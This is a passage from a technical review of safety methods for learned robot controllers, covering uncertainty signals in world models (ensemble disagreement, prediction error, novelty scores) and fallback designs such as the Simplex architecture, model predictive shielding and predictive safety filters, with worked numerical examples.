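Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, built ensemble disagreement into the world model itself. They worked on offline reinforcement learning with physical states such as joint angles and speeds. Their method has five steps:

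1. Train several models on the same data, each from different random starting weights.
2. For each state and action, find the largest distance between any two of their predictions.
3. If this distance exceeds a threshold, label the state and action "unknown" and send the rollout to an artificial state called HALT.
4. Keep the rollout in HALT permanently, with a reward of −κ at every step.
5. Train the policy in this modified model.

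Suppose four models predict speeds of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6 m/s. The largest gap is 0.6, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the rollout halts. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1 and γ is 0.99, then HALT has a value of −100, the worst possible return.

Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's return in the modified model cannot exceed its real return by more than

2γ·r_max·α/(1−γ)²

if the model has the right starting states. Here α is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real next state over all "known" states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the limit is 19.8 for α = 0.001. For α = 0.01 it is 198, almost the whole range of possible returns. The proof also needs a detector that labels a prediction "known" only when its accuracy is guaranteed. The practical version relies on agreement among four models, which guarantees nothing about accuracy.

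In simulation, the method still had the best average result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. Without the halt state, policies often matched earlier methods at first, but on three of the four robots they could get worse after a few hundred updates. With the halt state, the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real return. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent construction that ends the rollout without the large penalty.

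### Unfamiliar predictions as failures

A safety filter trained inside a world model inherits the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car with two forbidden regions, one of which the car never entered in the world model's training data. When the car entered that region in a rollout, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe position. A critic trained on such rollouts would learn that driving into the region is harmless.

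UNISafe treats unreliable predictions as failures in their own right. Each member of an ensemble predicts a probability distribution over the next latent. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. The subtraction removes uncertainty due to chance and leaves uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If two models both predict a 50% chance of slipping, u is 0, but if one predicts a 100% chance and the other 0%, u is 1 bit.

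UNISafe then replaces the safety margin l(z) with

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a scaling factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a predicted state with a comfortable margin of 0.8 but an uncertainty of 0.7 gets a margin of −0.2 and counts as a failure. The critic learns from this margin in the usual way, so its value also becomes negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid an unreliable prediction. The safe policy learns to return to states where predictions are reliable.

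Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold ε on familiar situations because no examples of truly unfamiliar ones exist. As with any threshold calibrated on normal runs, this limits false alarms but not missed warnings. In a test with a simulated car that had never left its safe area, the resulting critic rejected 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. When ε was raised by 0.3, it rejected only 43% of unsafe states. When ε was lowered by 0.3, it rejected 96% of unsafe states and accepted 85% of safe ones.

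In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. The last two rows use the same filter but measure uncertainty differently. The first uses a novelty score for the latent and action, and the second uses a simpler ensemble measure that does not separate ignorance from chance.

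| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with novelty score | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with simpler ensemble measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter, but it replaced five times as many actions. The simpler measure had slightly fewer failures, largely because the robot often did not finish the task. Seo and colleagues also used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the latent filter did.

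They also warn that a prediction can be wrong in familiar territory, and that UNISafe assumes no unknown disturbance appears during operation.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar latents

MOReL and UNISafe rely on disagreement rising when a rollout goes wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in the type of world model used by Dreamer, a popular family of agents that learn from predicted sequences. Such a model corrects its latent with every new camera image during operation, but during a rollout it has no images to correct its predictions.

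The researchers trained two versions of the model on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each task. They added two components to each version: an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent, and a decoder that reads body-part positions from a latent. From each run, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest. They made ten 50-step rollouts from each state, then executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted and real positions.

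From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. From familiar states, the error also grew, but disagreement stayed low throughout. When the model received an image at every step, the initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank instead.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which predicted latents drift towards regions that the training data cover well. The ensemble members agree in those regions, even if the real system is in a different state. For example, a rollout that starts with a simulated runner off balance might soon show it running normally, when it would actually have fallen.

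The drift also makes plans look better than they are. Over 5,000 rollouts per setting, the models consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. When the models received an image at every step, their reward predictions were accurate. Familiar regions seem to coincide with successful behaviour, so a rollout that drifts towards them appears to succeed. Penalising disagreement would do little to stop a planner from exploiting this error, because disagreement is low where the predicted rewards are too high.

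Models of physical state behaved differently. When an ensemble predicted HalfCheetah's joint angles and speeds, rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable and disagreement stayed high, as MOReL requires. This contrast comes from selected rollouts in two simulations, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. The measurements of disagreement, position error and reward in the Dreamer-type models are stronger evidence.

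Other latent models may not drift in this way. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors for DINO-WM on PushT and found that their disagreement rose steadily over 50 steps but became less useful for telling good predictions from bad ones. Its rank correlation with the real error in the block's position fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 after 15 steps. Disagreement and error both grow with time, so counting steps predicted the error about as well as disagreement did.

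### Changed physics in a familiar scene

Khan and Šiljak also changed the physics partway through 200 runs and compared these with otherwise identical runs without the change. They gave the models real images at every step so that the change could affect their predictions. The table shows how much each quantity changed relative to the unchanged run.

| Change | Error in block position | Prediction error in the latent | Ensemble disagreement |
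|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

On the slippery floor, disagreement fell by almost a quarter while the real error nearly tripled. Changing only the lighting raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. With alarm thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, disagreement flagged 2% of the slippery runs and 6% of the shoves, while prediction error flagged 85% of the shoves.

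The figures for the shove are from the step in which it happened, before it could appear in the models' input. Two steps later, when that input included the displaced block, disagreement was still 26% lower than in the unchanged run.

This seems to happen because the predictors ignore how the block moves. Each receives three consecutive frames. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion, predictions on the slippery floor were about as accurate as before. Using frames from a different scene instead made the predictions worse. The training data contained only one level of friction, and on a normal floor the block stops when the pusher stops, so the block's motion was of little use for prediction during training.

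A larger or more varied ensemble would probably not solve this, because evidence that none of the models use won't make their predictions differ. The experiment used only three predictors on one task, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model. More training would change how often the alarms go off, but the released model made equally little use of the block's motion, so limited training does not explain the main problem.

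### Novelty and reachability

A novelty score that examines one image at a time has the same weakness, since a slippery floor and a dry one can look identical. It may also fail when the model turns an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking prediction. In UNISafe's car test, a critic based only on the novelty of the latent rejected 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when the score also accounted for the action. Tian and colleagues found that novelty scores were similarly poor at identifying adversarial plans.

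*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) checks only whether the predicted state could follow from the current one under any action. It adds noise to the second of two consecutive latents from real data and trains a network to estimate the correction that would remove it. The warning score is the size of the correction the network estimates for a new prediction. A predicted image in which the agent has passed through a wall should need a large correction.

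The network needs no examples labelled as errors. It separated the more accurate half of DINO-WM's predictions from the less accurate half with a score of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple estimate of how common each latent is.

MEND cannot detect a prediction that is possible but wrong. If a robot turns left and the model predicts a normal right turn, the predicted state is reachable and needs little correction. Checking whether the prediction matches the action should help, but on Wall this check scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, which also compares actions with predictions, worked well on the same task, possibly because it was tested on actions from a planner searching for the model's errors, while MEND's test used recorded trajectories.

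### An uncertainty set built from observed error

Cao and Bansal base their safety filter on prediction error, the gap between predicted and observed latents. To show why, they trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car that must avoid obstacles, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as the model expects. UNISafe's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed in that test too. Prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter based on it steered the car away in time.

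At each step, their filter does the following:

1. Encode the new observation and measure its distance from the latent that the model predicted.
2. Add this error to a record of earlier errors, and use adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius that should cover most of them.
3. Predict the next latent for the proposed action.
4. Search within that radius of the prediction for the latent with the lowest safety value.
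5. Execute the action if this lowest value is above the threshold. Otherwise, use the safe policy.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.4. While the model is accurate, the radius is small and the lowest safety value within it is 0.3, so the filter accepts the action. On the slippery floor the radius grows and the lowest value falls to −0.1, so the safe policy takes over, even though the predicted latent's own value is still 0.4.

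The radius has an upper limit, set from calibration trajectories, because too large a radius would include latents that don't correspond to any real situation. The filter starts at this limit and becomes less restrictive as it gathers evidence. But if the real error exceeds the limit, the search may miss the true state.

A theorem gives a loose upper bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings used for the simulated arm, this happens on at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of steps, with 95% probability, where T is the number of steps. In a 100-step run, up to 47% of errors could therefore lie outside the radius. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene.

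The simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. Cao and Bansal then made the model's time step too long or too short, or delayed its observations by up to four steps. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter or ACoFi.

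UNISafe had even fewer failures under the changed conditions, but the robot often stalled because the ensemble's disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold and the safe policy kept interrupting the task. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's many kinds of contact made the ensemble members disagree more often. Disagreement was therefore often too high on the arm, although it had been too low on the slippery car. Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more episodes unfinished under the changed conditions, because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention. They consider an unfinished episode less serious than a failure because the vase is still standing.

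In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded action sequences under three conditions: normal operation, a sudden jerk that threw the tomato, and observations delayed by ten steps (two thirds of a second). For each condition, they used 20 sequences that had originally succeeded and 20 that had failed. They tested four filters this way, for a total of 480 runs.

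In normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. With the sudden jerk, the latent filter and ACoFi prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe's ensemble flagged the jerk as unfamiliar. With delayed observations, the new filter still prevented many failures, twice as many as the next best filter. The exact differences are uncertain because the test used few sequences. These runs also don't show whether UNISafe would have stalled on the real robot, because they replay fixed actions and the task policy cannot react to an intervention.

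Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method has no formal safety guarantee and is reactive, meaning it can become more cautious only after an error has appeared. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, but this was within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

### Hallucination as a gap in the data

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) defines hallucination as a rollout that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics. The paper distinguishes three kinds. The model may get the scene wrong, for example by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of a familiar one. It may ignore the action, or it may predict an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

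They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- The round-trip residual is the change in a predicted latent after the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again.
- Flow instability is how much the prediction keeps changing as the model refines it from noise.
- Inter-seed variance is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise.

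Fast motion raises all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion in the task. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's loss of accuracy. The signals are available before the robot acts. But the sequences came from many tasks of varying difficulty, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between tasks rather than which moments within a task are dangerous.

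Hansen and Wang found that hallucinations were concentrated where training data were sparse. Sampling all tasks equally during training, instead of all video frames, improved all three signals and made rollouts more accurate. For ten new tasks, they used the round-trip residual to seek out trajectories the model would probably mispredict, and collected 50 per task. Planning with the retrained model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.276 without new data and 0.362 with data from an expert. Data from random actions lowered the score to 0.228. With only three test episodes per task, the smaller differences are uncertain. On a real robot, seeking out unpredictable trajectories could be dangerous.

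These findings are compatible with the failures on slippery floors, because Hansen and Wang studied situations missing from the training data, while Khan and Šiljak studied a familiar scene in which the same action had a new result. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on several levels of friction would fix their example, but the next change may involve something else that the training data held constant. Data collection can prevent errors that the designer or a warning signal can find in advance, but a robot still needs to check its predictions against observations to catch the rest.

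### Detection delay and false alarms

The threshold for prediction error determines how quickly a trigger responds and how often it interrupts normal operation. Suppose a controller runs at 15 steps per second. On a dry floor, its prediction error averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a slippery floor, the average rises to 1.6 with the same spread. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, four possible rules perform as follows:

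| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms on a dry floor | Average delay on a slippery floor | Chance of no alarm within one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error above 1.33 | 45 per minute | 0.07 s | Almost 0% |
| One error above 1.6 | 1.2 per minute | 0.13 s | 0.003% |
| One error above 1.8 | 1.7 per hour | 0.42 s | 7% |
| Two errors in a row above 1.6 | 1 per 10 hours | 0.40 s | 5% |

The lowest threshold gives a false alarm on only 5% of steps, but that is 45 a minute. Raising the threshold to 1.8 makes false alarms much rarer but triples the delay compared with 1.6. Waiting for two errors in a row gives about the same delay as the threshold of 1.8, with far fewer false alarms.

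This advantage depends on the errors being independent, but real errors often come in bursts. In one of Cao and Bansal's hardware runs, the prediction error rose sharply mid-task because the tomato bounced when the arm grasped the dustpan. If such a burst lasts several steps, a rule that waits for two errors in a row will still raise a false alarm. The designer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on complete recordings of normal operation instead of calculating it from single steps.

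The longer the delay, the more room the robot needs to stop. If it moves at 2 m/s and can brake at only 2 m/s² on the slippery floor, it needs 1 metre to stop. Under the two-in-a-row rule, it travels another 0.8 metres on average before the alarm, for a total of 1.8 metres. Raising the alarm after a single error above 1.6 reduces the total to about 1.3 metres but interrupts the robot more than once a minute on a dry floor. Planning for the average delay is not enough, because in 5% of cases the two-in-a-row rule raises no alarm within the first second, and the robot then needs more than 3 metres.

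## Fallback controllers and when to switch to them

A warning that the world model is wrong helps only if a fallback controller can still bring the machine to safety. The designer therefore has to know which states the fallback can recover from and make the system switch to it before the machine leaves those states.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The main controller performs the task and may contain errors. The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module checks each command from the main controller and chooses which controller acts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes one form of this check. The module computes which states could follow if the main controller acted for one more control interval and the fallback acted from then on. If any of those states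 breaks a rule, the fallback takes over immediately.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification, because the decision module needs only the proposed action.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can prevent all violations from that state onward. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) works out which states are recoverable for a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus a margin of 0.01 metres because an obstacle may stick out between two of its distance sensors. A state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away at full speed, or 0.26 metres away at half speed.

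### Why the machine stays safe

Let R be the set of all recoverable states. The decision module accepts the planner's action only if the next state is in R, and otherwise the fallback acts. A machine that starts in R then never commits a violation. The proof is by induction:

1. Suppose the current state is in R.
2. If the module accepts the planner's action, the next state is in R, because that is the condition for accepting it.
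3. If the module rejects the action, the fallback acts. The fallback can avoid every violation from the current state onwards, so it can also do so from the next state, which is therefore in R.
4. The next state is in R in both cases, and the same argument applies at every later step. No state in R is itself a violation, so none ever occurs.

The proof requires correct dynamics, a safe resting set, correct state estimates and timely switching. It holds whatever the planner proposes, even a collision at every step.

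The decision module needs an accurate dynamics model to predict the next state and the path the fallback would take from there. If the dynamics are uncertain, the module has to check every state that could follow. It can use a different model from the planner's. If they share a world model, a single error can make a plan look both good and recoverable.

No program can simulate the fallback forever, so the designer finds a safe resting set, which is a set of states in which the machine can safely remain. The module then checks that the fallback reaches this set within a fixed time. For a car, the set could be the states in which it is stationary and clear of traffic. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a larger resting set takes more work to compute in advance but allows a shorter forecast, which is less sensitive to noise and model error. The fallback should also return the machine to the set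 if a small disturbance pushes it out.

Wrong state estimates can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. If the rover's sensor shows an obstacle 0.45 metres away when the true distance is 0.35 metres, the module will accept full speed even though the rover can no longer stop in time to keep its margin. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state.

Switching may also fail because of a fault elsewhere in the computer. Abdi and colleagues note that an operating-system crash can stop the fallback or the decision module from running. In their design, the fallback runs first in every control cycle and places its command in the buffer for the motors. The main controller runs next, and the decision module runs last, replacing the fallback's command only if the new one is safe. If the main controller or the decision module crashes, the fallback's command stays in place.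 If the fallback itself misses its expected finishing time, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer from a read-only copy of its software. This works only if the restart is fast enough for the fallback to meet its deadline.

### A recoverable set estimated by simulation

When no formula for the recoverable set exists, a designer can estimate it by simulation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of a planned path. They simulated a fallback that steered towards a point one metre ahead on the path and never exceeded 0.5 m/s, running it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From the states they classed as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They subtracted 0.05 metres, the farthest the robot can travel in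 one control period, and used the remaining 0.631 metres in the switching rule.

They then tested two learned controllers on a simulated square track with sharp corners. They had deliberately stopped training one of them early. The table shows the results of 30 runs for each controller.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained controller alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
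| Undertrained controller with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained controller with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

The fallback kept both learned controllers within the one-metre limit, but both strayed farther than the 0.681 metres seen in the simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the random paths had not covered. The controllers stayed within the limit because it left enough margin above the simulated figure to cover the difference.

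The combined systems were also hardly faster than the fallback alone and strayed farther from the path, so the learned controllers added almost nothing on this track. On a gently curving track, the fully trained controller averaged 0.543 m/s with the fallback available, almost exactly the same as without it, which suggests the fallback hardly ever took over.

### Storing a plan that has already passed

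Verifying a fallback in advance can be impractical if it is a neural network or an optimiser. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each of its plans during operation instead. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The fallback produces a sequence of commands that starts with this action and is meant to end in safety.
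3. The decision module simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence if no state breaks a rule and the machine could then repeat the last command forever without a violation.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one.
5. The machine executes the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.

If the module rejects the new sequence or runs out of time, the machine continues with the sequence it stored earlier. Only a safe sequence can replace the stored one, so the stored sequence stays safe even if the fallback controller makes mistakes, provided that the first stored sequence is safe and the module's model of the machine is correct.

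In one test, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. Both controllers were optimisers, and the researchers limited the iterations of each to provoke errors. The module rejected the new sequence 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

A second test used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had analysed that system mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, but adding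 the module kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The checks could also make the fallback less intrusive. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart by sending them on wide detours. The checked system let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and fly much straighter routes.

The controllers chose new commands every two seconds. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so in two seconds it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft. A longer forecast would need faster or parallel computing. If a check does not finish in time, this does not endanger the aircraft, but the main controller cannot act.

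### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding applies a similar check to a learned policy. The shield predicts the state the policy's action would lead to, then simulates a fixed fallback from there for N steps. If the fallback reaches a safe resting state, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise, the fallback acts. This avoids computing the recoverable set in advance, because the shield only tests one state at a time.

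The fallback can prevent the machine from ever finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues) gives the example of a robot whose path to a goal leads past an obstacle. If the fallback can only brake, it stops the robot in front of the obstacle, the policy proposes the same path again, and the fallback stops the robot again.

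The DMPS method replaces the braking command with a short search. Whenever the shield rejects an action, a planner looks for the n-step sequence with the highest predicted return, which includes Q, the learned policy's estimate of the return after the last step. The original fallback must be able to recover from every state in the sequence. If the planner finds no such sequence, the original fallback acts. An error in Q can make the robot take a poor route but not an unsafe one, because the recoverability check does not use Q.

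On eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, DMPS with five-step plans averaged 21 shield interventions per episode, compared with 90 for ordinary shielding. In the hardest task, the agent had to pass through gaps in two thick rotating walls. In one version, ordinary shielding intervened 240 times per episode, the agent usually failed to get past the first wall, and the average return was −0.9. With DMPS, the shield intervened 24 times per episode and the average return was 13.0.

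Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited search, the return lost through interventions shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the plan length n grows. This gives little assurance for short plans, because with γ = 0.99, γ⁵ is still 0.95. The safety guarantee assumes a deterministic environment and a perfect model of it. Each search took about 0.4 seconds in their unoptimised software.

### Predictive safety filters

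A shield rejects every state from which its fixed fallback would fail, even if another manoeuvre would work. If a rover is too close to a wall to brake but could still steer past it, a shield with a braking fallback treats the state as unrecoverable. A predictive safety filter instead searches for any safe plan and executes the first action of the plan that changes the proposed action least. With a as the proposed action and u₀ as the first action of the plan, it minimises

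‖a − u₀‖²

subject to the conditions that every state in the plan is permitted and that the last one lies in a safe resting set, which researchers in this field call the terminal set.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build such a filter, UPSi, on an ensemble of neural networks. For each step of the plan, it predicts a region that should contain every state the machine could reach, and the whole region must satisfy the conditions. UPSi also requires the model to be reliable throughout the plan. For each state variable, it calculates

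certainty = variance due to chance / (variance due to chance + variance due to ignorance)

where the variance due to ignorance comes from ensemble disagreement. If the two variances are 0.09 and 0.01, the certainty is 0.9. If the second rises to 0.03, the certainty falls to 0.75. The average over all state variables must stay above a threshold, which was 0.7 or 0.9 in the tests. Because certainty is a ratio, UPSi tolerates more disagreement where the environment itself is noisier.

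The predicted regions provably contain all possible outcomes if, wherever certainty is high, the model has no systematic error and does not underestimate random disturbances. The designer must also know how large the disturbances can be and how sharply the dynamics can change. In a test where both limits were known, 100,000 simulated trajectories of a cart with a pole stayed inside the predicted regions.

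The main experiments used simpler regions and let the optimiser violate the conditions for a large penalty, so the formal guarantees no longer held. The table compares UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that had no certainty condition. The last column gives ranges across training runs.

| Task | State variables | No plan found, XMPSC | No plan found, UPSi | Time per UPSi decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
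| Pendulum | 2 | 0.56% | 0.04% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 7.15% | 0.75% | 0.27–1.68 s |
| Drone | 12 | 0.65% | 0.42% | 10–26 s |

UPSi also had fewer violations than XMPSC during training, especially on Cartpole and the drone, and earned about as much reward as a method without a filter. But UPSi takes at least 10 seconds per decision, which is too slow to control a real drone.

When UPSi finds no plan, it continues with the last one it found. For the drone, a plan had nine steps, so eight commands remained after the first. If these run out before the filter finds a new plan, it executes the policy's action unchecked, and the machine loses its protection. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose to execute the policy's action because the terminal set grows during training and may come to include states that the original safe controller cannot handle. Black-Box Simplex avoids this loss of protection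 by storing only sequences whose last command the machine can safely repeat forever.

### When the alarm comes too late

An alarm that responds to model error does not show whether the fallback can still succeed. Phan and colleagues describe an extreme case, an artificial pancreas that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose dangerously, and the controller cannot remove a dose it has given, so the fallback can only switch off the pump.

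Suppose a patient's glucose is 6 mmol/L and must not fall below 4, and that each dose eventually lowers it by 0.5. The state is recoverable if at most four doses have yet to take effect. Now suppose the patient's sensitivity to insulin changes, so each dose lowers glucose by 0.75. The prediction error rises only after glucose has started to fall faster than expected. If four doses are already in the body by then, glucose will fall to 3 even if the alarm is correct and the pump stops immediately.

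The evidence appears only after the doses, so a more sensitive alarm would not solve this. The designer can instead calculate the recoverable set for the greatest sensitivity the patient might plausibly have. At that sensitivity, each dose lowers glucose by 0.75, so two doses would bring it to 4.5 and three to 3.75. The decision module should therefore never allow more than two doses at once, so that the fallback works whether or not an alarm sounds.

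An alarm is still useful because the patient's sensitivity may exceed the limit the designer assumed. The fallback should take over if the next state would be unrecoverable or if the alarm sounds. If the alarm were the only trigger, the planner may already have brought the patient to a state from which the fallback can't recover. The recoverability check isn't enough by itself either, because it would leave the planner in control even when there is evidence that the check's model is wrong.

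UPSi partly combines the two by rejecting any action that leaves no safe plan through well-understood states, which keeps the planner from entering unfamiliar territory without a way back. It does not help when a familiar-looking floor has become slippery, because the ensemble's predictions may still agree there.

### Handing control back

In early Simplex systems, the main controller stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. Returning control automatically lets the machine finish its task, and it does not weaken the safety proof as long as the decision module still checks every action.

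Returning control to the planner too soon can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. Suppose the rover's fallback takes over when an obstacle is 0.41 metres away and returns control as soon as the distance is slightly greater. If the planner still steers towards the obstacle, control may switch at almost every step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out motors, interrupt other components and make a ride unpleasant.

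Phan and colleagues set a larger obstacle distance for returning control to the planner than for switching to the fallback. Their fallback controller brakes the rover, turns it in a safe direction and drives it until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed, so the planner keeps control for at least a few steps. For the artificial pancreas, they instead return control once the main controller can run in simulation for 10 time units without triggering the fallback.

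Switching quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone, so Jäger and colleagues keep the fallback in control for a minimum time, called the dwell time, to let it settle the robot. They set it to 12.45 seconds, the longest the fallback had needed in simulation to return to the path. This is one reason their robot was so slow on the square track.

Handing back control helps little if the main controller repeats its mistake, so Phan and colleagues also retrain it while the fallback is active. At each step, they simulate what the main controller would have done and penalise any action that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs with the rover. They then tested the main controller alone from 1,000 starting positions. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before the retraining, and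 reached the target in 970, up from 865. Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less than the 71,000 updates made during retraining.

The penalties were essential in a separate test on a simulated pendulum. When the researchers trained policies only on the safe replacement actions, all 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable action. When they trained policies on the rejected proposals instead, with a penalty, no runs did. A policy apparently does not learn to avoid mistakes unless its training includes their consequences.

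### Safe by never finishing

Mehmood and colleagues note that a decision module can trivially achieve safety by rejecting every new command. They therefore also prove transparency, which means that the main controller always stays in control if it proposes only recoverable actions, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real fallbacks and decision modules fall short of these conditions to varying degrees, so a safety test should also report how often the machine completes its task.

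In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, a policy trained with a penalty for violations committed no violations in one version of the task with two thick rotating walls. But its return was negative, because it had learned to avoid both the walls and the goal. If the comparison had counted only violations, this policy would have tied with DMPS, which reached the goal.

Letting the main controller propose a second action can reduce unnecessary stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) improves on an earlier system for autonomous vehicles whose only response to a missed obstacle was a full stop. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the violated limits to the main controller and requests a new proposal. It executes the new action only if that action passes the same check, and otherwise overrides it. The safety proof still holds because no action reaches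 the vehicle unchecked, but the second proposal has to arrive in time.

### When stopping is unsafe

Some machines cannot stop safely. An aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air, so its resting set may be a circle that it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. Mehmood and colleagues suggest such circles for groups of aircraft, to give people time to intervene. But an aeroplane eventually runs out of fuel, so a proof that it can circle forever without colliding does not show that it can land safely. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that can coast around another one on a safe orbit without using fuel, which comes closer to a permanent resting state.

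In other tasks, the machine can stop but the hazard continues. If a robot freezes while a pan of wax is on a hotplate, the wax keeps heating. Switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but it also lets glucose rise. Phan and colleagues' recoverable set covers only low glucose, although their target range also has an upper limit of 11 mmol/L. Their proof therefore does not rule out harm to the patient from a long period under the fallback.

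The designer has to include such delayed harms in the definition of a violation. This shrinks the recoverable set, and there may be states in which every available action eventually breaks some limit. The proof then applies only if the machine never enters those states.

### Learned fallbacks outside their training data

A learned fallback may have to act in situations that were absent from its training. Its training data may cover a task well but contain few examples of a robot that is already tipping or sliding. The safe policy for bags of sweets failed with an unfamiliar brand, and the neural networks in the F-16 test, which were designed for two aircraft, failed with three.

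Switching to a fallback is riskier when it was trained inside the planner's own world model. An alarm that the model is wrong also casts doubt on the fallback, which learned from the same predictions and may rely on manoeuvres that work only in the model.

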